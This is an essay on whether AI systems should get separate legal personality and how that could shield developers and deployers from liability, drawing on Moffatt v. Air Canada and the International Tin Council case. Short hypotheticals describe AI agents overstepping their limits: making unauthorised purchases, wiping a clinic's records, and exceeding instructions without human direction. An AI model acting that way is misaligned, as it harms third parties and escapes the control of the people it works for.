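# Separate Legal Personality for AI Entities and the Risk of Liability Shields

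## Legal personality, limited liability and the question for AI

Legal personality is the capacity to hold legal rights and duties in one's own name. Human beings have it from birth. Companies, universities and states have it too, which is why a customer can sue a company without finding its shareholders. AI systems do not have it, but some lawyers and technologists want to give it to them. The main worry is that if an AI system owes its own debts, the people who built it and profit from it may owe nothing, and anyone it harms may go uncompensated. A liability shield is a legal arrangement that stops a harmed person from recovering compensation from the people behind an entity.

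A very small dispute over an airline refund came close to raising the question of legal personality for AI. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and the same day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline's chatbot gave the impression that a traveller could fly first and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying the ticket. This was wrong, and a page the chatbot linked to ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied for the refund within a week, and exchanged emails with the airline through the winter. An airline representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Moffatt received no refund.

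In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including its chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, said this amounted to arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He found negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

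The idea that the chatbot was a separate entity was the tribunal's interpretation of a weak argument, so one should not read too much into it. But if the argument had succeeded, Moffatt would have won a judgment against a chatbot with no bank account or other assets. Creditors of the International Tin Council, an organisation of states, were in much the same position when it ran out of money in the 1980s.

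Legal personality for the chatbot would not alone have freed Air Canada from liability. The airline's call-centre staff are legal persons, and an employer is still liable for what its staff tell customers in the course of their work. Air Canada also needed a rule under which the chatbot's responsibility replaced the airline's. Much of the argument over AI personality conflates legal personality with this kind of rule.

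### What a legal person is

The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, raised the possibility of separate legal personality for AI in its discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025). The paper describes personality as a bundle of abilities to own property, acquire rights and owe obligations, make contracts, and sue and be sued. It adds that different kinds of legal person can hold different bundles. Artificial Lawyer's *Should AI Be Granted ‘Legal Personality’?* (2025) reproduces the passage.

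On the traditional view, anything that can hold a legal right or duty is a legal person. Kurki (2023) argues in *Legal Personhood* that this definition requires too little, and reserves the term for those who hold a large cluster of rights and duties, no single one of which is essential. An infant can own property and sue through a guardian but, unlike an adult, cannot sign a contract and is not liable for damage. European companies trade and litigate much as adults do, but they typically lack human rights.

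So a legislature that declared AI systems to be persons would have settled very little until it said which rights and duties came with the title. Kurki suggests three dimensions on which to place an AI system:

- Separateness: does the system have rights and duties of its own, apart from anyone else's, and can someone revoke them?
- Competence: can it make binding contracts, or can another person cancel them?
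- Responsibility: does the harm it does count as its own act, or as the act of its owner or operator?

Air Canada's chatbot scored zero on all three. The fear of a liability shield concerns the highest scores on the third, where the law attributes virtually all harm to the system alone. A statute could give an AI system high scores on the first two without changing the liability of the people behind it.

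Even a statute that uses the language of rights may not create a legal person. Virginia gives a delivery robot on a pavement "all the rights and responsibilities applicable to a pedestrian". Kurki doubts that this makes the robot a person, and notes that the same statute gives rights to bicycles. If a driver crushed one of the robots, the compensation would presumably go to its owner.

### A person, its money and its owners

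Being a legal person, having assets, and having owners whom the law protects from the entity's debts are three different things. They are easy to confuse because company law usually provides all three together.

In *Law and the Rise of the Firm*, Hansmann, Kraakman and Squire (2006) distinguish two kinds of protection and regard only the first, "entity shielding", as essential to a legal entity. Entity shielding protects a firm's assets from its owners' personal creditors. For example, a bookmaker cannot seize a company's lorries to recover a shareholder's gambling debts. "Owner shielding" protects the owners' houses and savings from the firm's creditors. Its complete form is limited liability, under which owners lose at most what they put in.

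A business can be a legal person without its owners having limited liability. In an American general partnership, the firm's creditors can pursue the partners' personal property. From 1849 to 1931, shareholders of California business corporations were each liable for a proportional share of the corporation's debts, though the corporations were still legal persons.

Liability rules and insurance can change how much a victim recovers without changing the company's legal personality. Suppose four people each put $2,500 into a company that runs an AI agent, and the agent does $1 million of damage to a stranger. The company has $10,000. Under limited liability, the stranger collects that $10,000 and bears the other $990,000. If the law divides the shortfall equally among the owners, each owes $247,500. If it makes each owner liable for the whole shortfall, the stranger can pursue the richest for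 all of it. If the company had bought $1 million of insurance, the stranger would be paid in full under any of these rules.

A company is undercapitalised if it has too little money or insurance to cover the harm its activity may cause. Whether an AI entity would be undercapitalised depends on how much money or insurance the law required it to hold, not on whether it is a legal person.

### Why limited liability exists, and whom it hurts

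*Limited Liability and the Corporation* (Easterbrook and Fischel, 1985) gives the classic argument for having limited liability even though it is optional. Someone who pays $100 for a share risks only $100, so they can buy small stakes in many firms without watching each firm's managers or checking whether the other shareholders can pay their part of a judgment. Shares trade at a single price because their value does not depend on the wealth of whoever holds them. This makes takeovers easier, and the threat of a takeover pushes managers to perform well. Managers can also take on risky but worthwhile projects, such as new products, without exposing investors to ruin.

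Most of these benefits arise in firms with many passive investors. They matter little for a company with one owner, and even less for an AI system with no shareholders. Supporters of limited liability for AI entities need a different argument, probably one about encouraging people to build and use them.

Lenders bear some of the risk that limited liability removes from owners, but they agree to do so. A bank is a voluntary creditor. It can inspect a company's accounts, charge more interest, demand a personal guarantee from the owner, or refuse to lend. Limited liability is only a starting point for bargaining between the two sides. Hansmann and colleagues note that English joint stock companies were writing it into their contracts before the law made it the default.

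A pedestrian hit by a company's van is an involuntary creditor, someone who is owed money because of a harm and who never chose to deal with the company or had a chance to bargain over the risk. No contract could have limited the pedestrian's claim in advance, so only a rule of law can limit it.

Hansmann and Kraakman's 1991 article *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* argues against limited liability in tort on the basis of this difference between lenders and tort victims. A tort is a civil wrong, such as negligence, for which the victim can claim damages. Limited liability in tort lets owners alone decide how much of their property to expose to claims from the people they may injure, which also weakens their reason to spend on precautions. The article proposes keeping limited liability toward lenders and dropping it toward tort victims, with each shareholder paying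 in proportion to the shares held.

Its evidence that firms exploit the rule is suggestive. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill, Shell announced plans to insulate itself from liability for spills by using independent contractors to move crude oil. Another study found that the number of small firms in hazardous American industries grew unusually fast between 1967 and 1980. That fits the theory, but the firms may have been founded for other reasons.

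Easterbrook and Fischel concede that involuntary creditors bear a risk for which nobody compensates them, but they expect that firms have their own reasons to insure, which should keep the risk small. Insurance works well for ordinary accidents but less well for catastrophes. Hansmann and Kraakman reported that in 1990 the most liability cover a corporation could normally buy was between $400 million and $500 million. Courts can also "pierce the veil", disregarding a company's separate personality to make its owners pay, but they rarely do.

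The line between the two kinds of creditor is not always clear. Hansmann and Kraakman's test is whether the victim could assess the risk beforehand and decline to deal. Moffatt was a paying customer but had no way of telling that one part of the website was less reliable than another, and so looks more like the pedestrian than the bank on this test.

In *Against Limited Liability*, LoPucki proposes basing liability on control instead of share ownership. Whoever controlled an entity at the time of a wrongful act would be liable for it, usually in a single lawsuit, whereas the proportional rule might require thousands. This suits AI entities better, since some of them may have no shareholders. But the rule may be hard to apply when an AI system makes the entity's decisions, because a claimant would still have to find a human controller.

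### Who pays today when an AI system does harm

Any new legal status for AI has to be judged against what a victim can recover now. The main potential defendants are usually the deployer (the person or firm that puts an AI agent to work) and the developer (the firm that built and trained the model).

The fullest account of the current position in England is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement on unintended harms published in final form on 7 July 2026. According to the law firm Freshfields' summary, AI systems have no legal personality and cannot be liable, so responsibility has to fall on existing persons, and English law can generally manage this without a new regime. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) lists those tools, including contract, negligence, product liability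 and misrepresentation. In commercial settings, contracts will often decide who pays, although a person harmed by a stranger's AI system has no contract to rely on. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability* reports that, because of the role of contracts, negligence cases were expected to be rare in the January draft.

A deployer is liable in negligence if it failed to take reasonable care, and it can also be liable for those who act on its behalf. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that a deployer should not be able to defend a negligence claim by saying that nobody could have predicted what the agent did. The test is whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it came about, and published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions have put every deployer on notice. This argument draws on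 older cases about human carelessness, and it seems right for familiar harms but less certain for unfamiliar ones.

The developer's liability is less settled. A developer can be negligent, and it may also face product liability if the law treats the AI system as a defective product. Under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, a court deciding whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after sale. Blycha and colleagues also point to a suit that California filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026. It alleges that the company developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards, but it is too recent to have settled any legal questions.

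This baseline can leave victims uncompensated. Negligence requires that someone was careless, and an agent may do damage even when everyone took reasonable care. The Law Commission warned of such "liability gaps", in which "no natural or legal person is liable" (quoted in Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood?*, 2025). The deployer may also be an undercapitalised company. Even without a law on AI personality, anyone can run an AI agent through a company with $10,000 in the bank.

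An AI entity with compulsory insurance could leave some victims better off than they are today if the deployer and developer also stayed liable. If the entity were liable instead of them, most victims would be worse off. According to Legal Futures, the Commission's list of reasons for AI personality includes filling gaps in liability. The list also includes encouraging innovation by separating developers from liability, which presents the liability shield as an advantage.

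### Two kinds of AI entity

The phrase "AI entity" can mean either an AI system that the law makes a person, or an ordinary legal person, such as a company or a foundation, in which an AI system makes the decisions.

Kurki draws a similar distinction for nature. New Zealand treats the Whanganui River as a legal person, but a state could also protect a mountain by creating a body to manage it, and the two approaches might work similarly in practice.

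The difference matters more with AI. A company has an entry in a register, and usually has owners or directors whom a claimant can name. An AI system can be copied, so a law that made the system a legal person would have to specify which copy owed the debt and which held the money. Such a person might also have no owners. In that case, its creators would not need limited liability, because they would have no legal tie to the debtor. An organisation run by AI is easier to identify, but also easier to set up, because it can use an existing legal form.

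The question has become practical because AI agents now act for people and firms in dealings with outsiders. If an agent with access to its user's payment account orders $5,000 of goods the user never wanted, the seller today seeks payment from the user, and they dispute whether the agent had authority to buy. Blycha and colleagues observe that current technical protocols can show that an agent exists and had permission to connect, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose a register that ties every agent to an identified legal person. If the agent were itself a legal person, the agent rather than the user would be the seller's debtor. A careful seller could ask for a deposit, but someone the agent defamed or defrauded could not.

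## The International Tin Council and its creditors

The International Tin Council was a legal person whose members were 23 states and the European Economic Community. In October 1985 it ran out of money, owing hundreds of millions of pounds to banks and metal brokers, and the creditors sued its members. In *Australia & New Zealand Banking Group Ltd., et al. v. Australia* (1989), the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, held that the members owed nothing, because only the Council was party to the contracts. Opponents of legal personality for AI cite the case as a warning to anyone who might have a claim against an AI entity.

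### How the Council ran up its debts

The price of tin swings widely, which hurts the countries that sell it and the manufacturers that buy it. From 1956, producing and consuming countries tried to steady the price through six successive treaties, the International Tin Agreements. The Council, based in London, ran the scheme. It set a floor price and a ceiling price. To keep the market price between them, it could limit its producing members' exports and trade from a "buffer stock", a reserve of tin and cash. A manager bought tin for the reserve when the price fell to the floor and sold tin when the price reached the ceiling.

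A reserve like this can run out of cash, as the Council's did in 1958. Mallory (1990) points out in *Conduct Unbecoming* that the Council was not insolvent then, because it had no bank debt and still owned the tin. Later treaties let it borrow against its tin. The first of these, in force from 1961, added that no consuming country would incur any obligation for such loans. The Sixth Agreement, in force from 1982, had no such provision and did not specify who would pay if the buffer stock owed more than it was worth. Its drafters provided for members to top up the account that paid the staff, but for the buffer stock they assumed that selling tin would always raise enough.

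The Sixth Agreement was weak from the start. The United States and Bolivia left, and Brazil, whose output was growing fast, never joined. Governments were to pay for 30,000 tonnes of tin, and loans were to cover another 20,000. Hansard (1985), the official record of debates in the British Parliament, gives the members' initial contributions as the equivalent of 19,666 tonnes at £7,084 a tonne, or about £139 million. Britain's share was £8 million.

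Meanwhile a recession had cut demand. In 1981 the world used only 85% as much tin as it produced, yet the Council raised its price range that year and then bought more than 51,000 tonnes in 1982 to keep the price from falling below that range. It also cut its members' exports by almost 40%, but Brazil and smugglers in Southeast Asia sold more to fill the gap.

Exchange rates made things worse. The Council set its floor price in Malaysian ringgit, which followed the US dollar, but did much of its buying in pounds on the London Metal Exchange. As the dollar rose against the pound, the floor price rose from about £7,000 a tonne in July 1982 to more than £10,000 in early 1985.

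Short of cash, the manager relied increasingly on forward contracts, agreements to buy or sell at a fixed price on a later date. These contracts tied up more tin for less money. Mallory compares the result to a pyramid scheme. Forward buying pushed up the price of tin, which raised the book value of the Council's existing tin and made the Council look sound enough to buy more.

In the spring of 1985 the pound recovered and the price of tin in pounds fell. The banks' security was worth less, so they asked for more, and in October they froze the Council's credit. On 24 October the manager telephoned the Exchange to say he had no funds left, and the Exchange suspended trading in tin. An auditors' report put the Council's gross liabilities at £897 million, a third of them owed to 16 financial institutions and the rest to brokers. The creditors' losses would be smaller than that, because tin could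 be set against the debts. But about 120,000 tonnes, equal to eight months of world consumption, needed a buyer, and by March 1986 the price had dropped below £4,000 a tonne.

### What the members and creditors knew

In May 1985 the Council's executive chairman warned the members in writing that if the market collapsed, tin sales might not cover the Council's debts, and the members would have to pay the rest. Canada and some other consuming countries wanted a lower floor price. Malaysia, a large producer, refused, and the voting rules let it block the change alone. In September the manager urged the members to stop "gambling on its good fortune" and provide more money. A group of producing countries began to plan a £60 million rescue, but the banks acted before any of the money arrived.

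The Council treated its trading as confidential and sent its members edited quarterly reports, months late. Britain and the European Economic Community tried to get better information in 1983, but the members could not agree on a reform.

The brokers had warnings too. In February 1984 a Bank of England official told the Exchange's representatives that nobody should assume a government would provide more money if the manager ran out. In June 1985 the British trade department told the Exchange that a British guarantee was unlikely. A few brokers stopped taking the Council's business, but most kept their profitable accounts. Neither the department nor the Bank of England warned the commercial banks.

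The banks later said they had always believed they were dealing with governments. Mallory calls this disingenuous. The banks had demanded tin worth 125% of their loans, which lenders do not usually ask of a solvent state, and they first responded to the default by asking the members for guarantees. Both actions are good evidence that the banks knew the Council was a separate debtor. They may still have expected its members to rescue it, as members had rescued other international organisations that ran short of money.

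### Recovering money from the Council

The Council was immune from legal proceedings in Britain, with exceptions such as waiver of immunity and the enforcement of arbitration awards. Several brokers had arbitration clauses in their contracts and won awards, the largest for about £16 million. The Council had accepted the authority of the English courts in a loan letter with Standard Chartered Bank, and a judge treated this as a waiver. At least five other banks had left arbitration clauses out of their loan documents.

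How much a creditor recovered depended heavily on how quickly it settled. In April 1986 the Council settled with two brokers and with Standard Chartered, which received 874 tonnes of tin and £1.2 million. When the other banks asked for similar terms, the Council had no free assets left.

Creditors of an insolvent company can normally ask a court to wind it up, so that an official collects the remaining assets and distributes them. A group of brokers petitioned to have the International Tin Council wound up, but the High Court held that it had no power to wind up an organisation of states. Creditors who had not acted quickly enough to recover their money from the Council had to seek it from the member states.

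### The case against the members

In *Maclaine Watson and Co Ltd v. Department of Trade and Industry* (1988), the Court of Appeal held that the member states would have had no immunity of their own if they had been liable, because the contracts were commercial transactions. The case therefore depended on whether the states owed anything.

In Britain a treaty does not change domestic law until Parliament legislates, and Parliament had never enacted the Tin Agreement. It had approved only a short 1972 Order, which gave the Council "the legal capacities of a body corporate" but did not mention the members' liability for the Council's debts. The creditors had four arguments for making the members pay, labelled A, B(1), B(2) and C in the House of Lords judgment.

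Argument A was that the Council was only a name under which the states had made the contracts themselves. The creditors argued that the Order created no separate person because it gave the Council the capacities of a corporation without incorporating it. Lord Templeman and Lord Oliver, who gave the main speeches, disagreed. States can already own land and make contracts, and they need no legislation to trade under a shared name. Giving these capacities to the Council made sense only if the Council was a person that could use them. Parliament also had good reason not to create an ordinary British company, which would have put an organisation of sovereign states under one member's company law. Both judges relied on *Salomon v. A. Salomon & Co. Ltd.* (1897), the leading English case on the separation between a company and its owners.

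Under argument B(1), the Council was a person, but its members were liable alongside it or as its guarantors. Britain, like the United States, has had entities of this kind. The partners in a Scottish partnership are liable for its debts, and an Act of 1844 made the members of English joint stock companies liable for the companies' debts. The judges agreed that Parliament could have created another such entity. But in English law only the parties to a contract are liable on it, unless a positive rule makes somebody else liable. Lord Templeman observed that Parliament "could have imposed some liability for the debts" on the member states, and that the Order imposed none.

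The most important part of the judgment for AI is Lord Oliver's statement that for this purpose there are "no gradations of legal personality". Once the Council was the party to the contract, it did not matter what type of person it was. On this reasoning, if a legislature creates a legal person without saying who must pay when that person cannot, the people behind it are not liable, at least for its contracts.

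Argument B(2) drew on international law. When a foreign company trades in England, English courts look to the law under which it was formed to decide whether its members owe its debts. A treaty had formed the Council, so the banks argued that international law should decide. They said that international law makes member states liable unless the treaty clearly excludes it. Lord Oliver admitted that he had at first found this route sustainable, but he rejected it for three main reasons:

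- In English law the 1972 Order, and not the treaty, had created the person that signed the contracts. Any liability of the members had to be in the Order.
- An English court could not enforce a treaty that Parliament had not enacted. Lord Oliver accepted that this would be true even if the treaty had contained an express promise by the members to cover all the Council's debts.
- The creditors had not shown that the rule existed. They pointed to 16 treaties that excluded members' liability, but a very large number of similar treaties did not mention it. The writers who supported the rule had published after the litigation began, and they left it unclear whether each member would owe a share or the whole. International lawyers drafted rules on the question only later.

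Lord Templeman also made the practical objection that, if each member had owed the full amount, every creditor would have collected from the United Kingdom. The United Kingdom would then have had to ask the other members for their shares through diplomacy.

The international law argument had split the Court of Appeal. Lord Justice Nourse dissented and would have held the members liable in the brokers' actions. As Mallory summarises his reasoning, the treaty did not deal with members' liability, so the court had to turn to general principles, and the writings of two jurists suggested that separate legal personality does not extinguish that liability. Lord Justice Kerr was also willing to read the treaty but found no sign in it that the members had meant to pay. Lord Justice Ralph Gibson thought that the court could not use the treaty in this way, and the House of Lords agreed with him. Nourse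 was the only one of the ten judges who considered the question, across three levels of court, to find the members liable.

Argument C was that the Council had acted as the members' agent. Someone who authorises an agent to make a contract is normally bound by it, even if the other side does not know they exist. The brokers argued that the members sat on the Council and directed it, so it must have been trading for them. Lord Oliver held that the court would again have to interpret the treaty, which it could not do. He thought the argument would have failed anyway, since shareholders can control a company without making it their agent. The brokers' standard contracts also described both sides as "principals", meaning each was acting for itself. The first judge had left open a separate allegation that some members had expressly authorised the manager to trade on their behalf, but the appeal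 did not cover it.

One broker tried to recover from the members indirectly by asking the court to appoint a receiver, an official who would take over any right the Council had to reimbursement by its members. The broker alleged that the members had known how bad the Council's finances were and had let the trading continue. The court refused to appoint a receiver because any right to reimbursement would have to come from the treaty.

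The creditors also sued in tort, alleging that the members had misrepresented the Council's position, both negligently and fraudulently. According to Mallory, a High Court judge struck the claim out in February 1989. He held that the members owed the creditors no duty of care because the business was commercial. The fraud claim failed because English law required a written statement about the Council's creditworthiness from the members themselves, and they had made none.

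Lord Griffiths agreed with the other Law Lords "with regret" and said that the creditors had suffered "a grave injustice". When Parliament first legislated for international organisations in 1944, a minister had said that it "need have no qualms" about one of them failing to honour a contract. Lord Griffiths thought that the governments should pay in proportion to their contributions to the buffer stock, but that only diplomacy could bring this about. Lord Templeman was less sympathetic, saying that traders had known since 1897 that they dealt with a corporation "at their peril" if they did not obtain guarantees or adequate security.

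### The settlement

Accounts of the case often end with the judgment, but the creditors did get some money from the members.

A deal had come close once before. At the end of 1985 the banks and brokers proposed a new company that would take over the Council's tin and debts and sell the tin slowly over three years. Governments would have supplied £200 million of its £270 million in capital. Most members conditionally supported a later version, but in March 1986 it was vetoed by Thailand and Indonesia, whose share would have been £15 million. The next day the British trade minister, Alan Clark, told the House of Commons that the United Kingdom had been prepared to accept its share of the Council's liabilities (Hansard, 1986).

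Talks resumed in May 1989, while the appeal to the House of Lords was pending. The members offered £150 million, and the creditors reportedly came down from £225 million to £182.5 million. The creditors lost the appeal in October. In December, Britain and Japan offered to pay more than their proportionate shares, and the two sides settled without the members admitting liability.

Hansard (1990) contains the official terms of the settlement, which the trade secretary gave to Parliament on 16 January 1990. All known creditors of the buffer stock supported a settlement of £182.5 million, payable on 30 March 1990. Britain would contribute up to £31.79 million, or about 17%, although it had put in only about 6% of the members' initial contributions.

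The creditors probably recovered well under half of what they claimed, after waiting more than four years. The exact share is unclear because Mallory reports claims of £513 million and a remaining loss that the creditors put at almost £300 million, and these figures do not quite fit a settlement of £182.5 million.

No court had ordered the members to pay, but the Court of Appeal had said they were "at least morally obliged" to provide the money. The British government wanted to protect the London Metal Exchange, and the creditors had also sued the European Economic Community in the European Court of Justice. It is not clear which of these pressures mattered most.

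The settlement covered the banks and brokers but gave nothing to the miners who lost their jobs after the price collapsed, including about 5,000 in Malaysia and 8,500 in Thailand. The miners had never dealt with the Council and had no claim against it or its members. Some of their jobs would probably have been lost anyway, because the Council had been holding the price above the market level.

### The case as a warning about AI

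In 2017, after the European Parliament raised the possibility of treating robots as "electronic persons", opponents cited the Tin Council. They argued that a legal duty is worth little if nobody can enforce it, as the Council's creditors had found. They also feared two kinds of abuse.

One risk is that people would use undercapitalised AI entities as liability shields. Courts rarely pierce the corporate veil, and in the Tin Council case they found no rule that let them hold the Council's members liable for its debts.

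The second is that an AI entity might harm people when nobody owns or directs it. A company has owners or managers, whereas an AI system might operate for years without instructions from anyone. Even a court willing to look past the entity's separate personality would then find no one to hold liable. The law could require the creators to fund an account for the AI entity at the start, but the money could run out. A court can still imprison a person who has no money, but it is hard to see what the equivalent would be for software.

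The Tin Council is evidence for the first fear, though the members do not seem to have set out to escape liability. They lost the money they had put in. The shield came from a gap in the legislation, and Lord Griffiths thought Parliament had never envisaged such an outcome. This arguably makes the case more relevant to AI, because a legislature could create a liability shield without anyone intending it. The case offers little evidence for the second fear, because everyone knew who the Council's members were.

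The opponents also blamed the result partly on the Council's novelty, which left the judges without helpful precedents. This seems only half right. No court had dealt with an insolvent organisation of states before, but the House of Lords settled the contract question with an ordinary rule of company law. The creditors were in difficulty because the Council had a company's separate personality, but they lacked the protections that usually come with it, such as the power to have an insolvent debtor wound up. Lawmakers could easily repeat this mistake if they gave AI systems legal personality before deciding how to close down an insolvent one.

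### Where the comparison breaks down

Much of the judgment would not apply to an AI entity. The rule against enforcing treaties that Parliament has not enacted was central to the international law argument, the agency argument and the request for a receiver. If an ordinary statute created the AI entity, a court could read its founding documents and enforce any promise by its developer to cover its losses. The entity would also have no immunity unless the legislature granted it.

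The banks and brokers were also voluntary creditors, and the brokers had received specific warnings. Lord Templeman's lack of sympathy would be just as fair toward a firm that rented computing power to an AI entity without asking for a guarantee.

The main judgment also concerned contracts, whereas a stranger injured by an AI system would usually sue the developer or deployer for negligence. The creditors' negligence claim failed because the business was commercial. Courts are more willing to find a duty of care when carelessness causes physical injury, so the case does not show that legal personality alone would protect a careless developer.

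In other respects, strangers harmed by an AI entity would be worse off than the tin creditors. They cannot follow Lord Templeman's advice to obtain guarantees, because they do not choose to become creditors, and lenders who take security leave less for them. Suppose that a statute gives AI entities the capacities of a company and says nothing else, and that one such entity has $50,000. It rents $400,000 of computing power on credit. Then, while working for a client, it wipes the records of a clinic that has never heard of it, costing the clinic $400,000. If the two creditors share the money equally, each gets $25,000. But if the computing firm had taken the $50,000 as security in advance, much as the banks took the Council's tin, the clinic would get nothing from the entity.

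The tin creditors were also unusually well placed to put pressure on the Council's members. The members were known and mostly solvent, and some cared about London's reputation as a financial centre. Even so, they took four years to agree to pay part of the debt. An AI entity's creator might be anonymous, bankrupt or in another country, and probably no government would feel obliged to step in.

Bringing a case of this kind is also expensive. The appeal to the House of Lords took 26 days of oral argument and involved 24 barristers. Banks could pay for that, but a clinic with a $400,000 loss could not. Strangers would often be slow to claim, because they would first have to find out which AI entity had harmed them. By then, quicker creditors might have taken its assets, as happened with the Council's tin.

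Lord Templeman's remark about Parliament suggests a remedy for the first kind of abuse. A statute creating AI entities could follow Hansmann and Kraakman's distinction and make the developer or deployer liable to strangers the entity harms but not to its lenders. One sentence in the 1972 Order could have imposed similar liability on the Council's members. Such a rule would not help if the developer had disappeared by the time the harm occurred. Compensation would then have to be funded in advance, through compulsory insurance or a compensation fund.

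## When members answer for an international organisation

The Tin Council's creditors lost partly because they could not show that international law made member states pay an organisation's debts. International lawyers later produced two texts on the question, one from a private association of scholars and judges in 1995 and one from a United Nations body in 2011. Under both, membership alone does not make a state responsible for an organisation. The exceptions are more useful for thinking about AI entities, because they describe what someone behind a legal person must do, know or promise before becoming responsible for it.

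### The Lisbon resolution of 1995

The earlier text is the Institut de Droit International's *The Legal Consequences for Member States of the Non-fulfilment by International Organizations* (1995), a resolution on which the British lawyer Rosalyn Higgins was rapporteur. It distinguishes two ways members might be liable for an organisation's debts. Under concurrent liability, a creditor can choose whether to claim from the organisation or its members, while under subsidiary liability it can claim from the members only once the organisation has defaulted. For example, a supplier owed £10 million by an organisation with £4 million in the bank could claim the full amount from a member straight away under concurrent liability, but would have to wait until the organisation failed to pay under subsidiary liability.

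According to article 6, no general rule of international law imposes either kind of liability on states "due solely to their membership". The article also rejects the tin creditors' inference from treaties that excluded members' liability, and adds that a state is not liable merely because it helped set up an organisation for its own purposes.

Under the exceptions in article 5, whether members are liable depends first on the organisation's own rules, including its founding treaty, its binding decisions and its established practice. A member may also be liable under a general principle such as abuse of rights, if it gave an undertaking, or if the organisation acted as its agent "in law or in fact", as the tin creditors had argued the Council did. Under article 4, members' liability is a question of international law even in a national court. The House of Lords had looked to British legislation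 instead, and a private association's resolution could not change that.

Unless the organisation's rules provide otherwise, Article 7 treats contract claims and other claims alike, so a cyclist hit by the organisation's lorry has no better claim against its members than a bank that lent it money. Hansmann and Kraakman's proposal, by contrast, favours tort victims over lenders.

The policy reasons in article 8 are to support the credibility and independence of international organisations and the creation of new ones. The resolution does not spell out the reasoning, but if states might have to pay for everything an organisation did, they would want to approve all of it, and some would refuse to join. Easterbrook and Fischel made a similar argument about shareholders.

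Under article 9, organisations should in exchange disclose who will pay. Third parties are entitled to know whether they can claim against the members, "so that they may freely choose their course of action". An organisation should state the position in its rules and contracts, in messages sent before the transaction, or in reply to anyone who asks. If it does none of these, that is a "relevant factor" in deciding whether the members are liable. Under this test, the Tin Council's creditors could have pointed out that the Sixth Agreement did not specify who would cover a shortfall, and the members could have replied that British officials had warned the brokers not to expect government money.

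Articles 10 and 11 deal with how members should pay. If an organisation's rules oblige them to fund its debts, each should normally pay in proportion to its regular contribution, which is close to what Lord Griffiths thought fair in the Tin Council case. An organisation should also provide in advance for paying its debts when it dissolves. If its rules do not, the members should normally be treated as having accepted any debts its remaining assets cannot cover. A state that withdraws less than a year before the dissolution still counts as a member.

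This last rule reverses the House of Lords' approach, under which silence meant members owed nothing. But the Institut put articles 8 to 12 under the heading "Desirable Developments", separately from its account of current law, so article 11 is a recommendation.

### Aid, control and coercion

The International Law Commission is a group of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly to codify and develop international law. Its *Draft articles on the responsibility of international organizations, with commentaries* (2011) covers "internationally wrongful" acts, meaning breaches of a treaty or another obligation under international law. In principle, an organisation with its own legal personality is solely responsible for its wrongful acts, but Articles 58 to 62 set out when a state is responsible too.

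Under Article 58, a state is responsible if it helps an organisation to commit a wrongful act, knows the circumstances of the act, and would itself have broken international law by doing the same thing. Assistance may also breach one of the state's own treaties. The Commission's example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which a state with nuclear weapons must not help a state without them to acquire any. The ban would seem to apply also to helping an organisation whose members include a state without nuclear weapons.

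A member does not become responsible for aiding an organisation's wrongful act merely by acting in accordance with the organisation's rules. Otherwise, every state that voted for a budget would answer for whatever the organisation did with the money. The Commission conceded that some cases would be hard to classify, and thought the size of the membership and the nature of the state's involvement would probably decide them. A state is still bound by its own obligations when it votes, and if its conduct inside the organisation breaches one of them, it is responsible under the separate rules on state responsibility that the Commission adopted in 2001.

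Under article 59, a state is responsible if it "directs and controls" an organisation in committing a wrongful act. The same conditions about knowledge and the state's own obligations apply as for aid, as does the exemption for members who follow the organisation's rules. The Commission distinguished this kind of control from taking part in the organisation's decisions. A state with a large share of the votes is therefore not responsible just because it usually gets its way, but it might be if it privately gives orders to the organisation's staff.

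Article 60 covers coercion, such as a host state threatening to cut off an organisation's electricity unless the organisation hands over a refugee it has a duty to protect. The state is responsible for the organisation's act if the state knows the circumstances and the act would have been wrongful without the coercion, even if the coercion excuses the organisation. The article has no exemption for members, because the Commission thought it highly unlikely that a member could coerce an organisation in accordance with the organisation's rules.

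### Using an organisation to avoid an obligation

The rule closest to the fear of liability shields is article 61, on circumvention. It applies when a member state takes advantage of an organisation's separate legal personality to avoid one of its own obligations. There are three conditions:

- The organisation has competence in the area that the state's obligation covers.
- The member state causes the organisation to commit the act.
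- The act would have breached the obligation if the state had committed it.

A state can be responsible under this article even if the organisation has broken no rule. Circumvention is more likely when the obligation does not bind the organisation, because the state can then use the organisation to avoid it. But "circumvents" implies an intention to avoid the obligation, so the state is not responsible if the result was unintended.

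The Commission took its examples from the European Court of Human Rights. In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), Germany had granted the European Space Agency immunity from employment claims. The court said states could not free themselves from the European Convention on Human Rights by giving powers and immunities to an organisation. It repeated the point in *Bosphorus v. Ireland* (2005), where Ireland had acted under a European Community regulation. In *Gasparini v. Italy and Belgium* (2009), two NATO employees complained about how the alliance settled disputes with its staff. The court held that states must ensure an organisation gives people "equivalent protection" to the Convention's.

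The three cases support the principle, but the states won each of them because the court was satisfied that the people affected had enough protection. The cases also concern human rights that individuals already held against the states, whereas someone with an unpaid invoice would have to identify an obligation that the organisation had helped the member state avoid.

### Acceptance and reliance

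Article 62 also makes a member responsible for an organisation's wrongful act if the member has accepted responsibility toward the injured party or has led the injured party to rely on its responsibility. The International Law Commission considered acceptance the least controversial basis for holding a member responsible. A state can accept responsibility expressly or by implication, and before or after the wrongful act.

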